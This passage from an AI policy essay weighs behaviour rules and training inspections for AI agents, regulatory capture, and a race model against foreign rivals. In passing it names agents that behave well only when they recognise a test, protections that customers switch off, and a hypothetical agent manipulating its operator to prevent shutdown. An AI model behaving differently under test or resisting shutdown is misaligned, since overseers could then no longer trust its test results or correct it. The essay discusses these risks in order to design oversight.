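A rule on behaviour would let each developer choose the method with the smallest κ. Such a rule might require an agent to obey verified stop requests in at least 99.9% of tests and to avoid destructive actions on day-long tasks. A developer could comply in name only by training the agent on the tests, or by relying on an agent that behaves well when it recognises a test. The developer could also test the agent with software protections that customers can switch off, as some GPT-5.6 users did before losing files.

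Combining tests with inspections would make the rules harder to evade. Regulators could set the required behaviour, test agents for it on new tasks drawn from real work with the protections switched off, and have inspectors compare the results with training records. A large difference between an agent's behaviour in official tests and in customers' accident reports could trigger a closer inspection. Inspecting the training, despite its flaws, may be the only option for dangers that no test can yet reproduce, such as a far more capable agent manipulating its operator to prevent a shutdown request.

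### New entrants and foreign rivals

The July statement drew accusations of regulatory capture, in which leading companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy with a voluntary federal framework that the government had discussed with the largest companies. Smaller companies have some reason for concern, because an audit may cost them as much as it costs a large developer, and they can't prepare to meet standards they can't read.

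Publishing the standards and paying for small developers' audits would answer part of this objection. Exempting small developers would answer more of it but would carry some risk, because developers that are behind have the most to gain from dropping a penalty. An exemption based on a model's capabilities would therefore be safer than one based on a company's size.

The other common objection is that domestic rules would help foreign competitors, particularly in China. Suppose domestic developers lead a foreign rival by 0.2, and neither side uses a penalty that would prevent an 8% chance of disaster. The domestic side wins 76.9% of the time. If a rule makes only the domestic side restore the penalty at κ = 0.05, that side wins 71.1% of the time, but the chance of disaster falls from 8% to 2.3%. At η = 0.8, its expected payoff rises from 0.750 to 0.764, so the rule is worth having even though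 the rival doesn't follow it. At κ = 0.20, the penalty eliminates the lead and the payoff falls to 0.592.

The objection is therefore weak against a narrow penalty and much stronger against one that seriously slows an agent's development. Amodei estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even a six-week delay could use up between a tenth and a quarter of that lead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to preserve its lead, and supports three bills that Amodei recommends for restraining China.

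A domestic rule can also bind foreign companies when they sell to domestic customers, as the AI Act does in Europe, but not when they train agents for use in their own countries. Covering those agents would take an international agreement. An analysis from Fudan University describes a proposal for a pause that would begin only if frontier laboratories in several countries stopped together under effective verification. An agreement on penalties could use the same condition, and each country would risk less by joining. If another country cheated, a country that kept its side would lose κ rather than all the progress it could have made during a pause. But cheating would be harder to detect, because inspectors can find a large training run by its use of chips and electricity, and dropping the penalty barely changes either.
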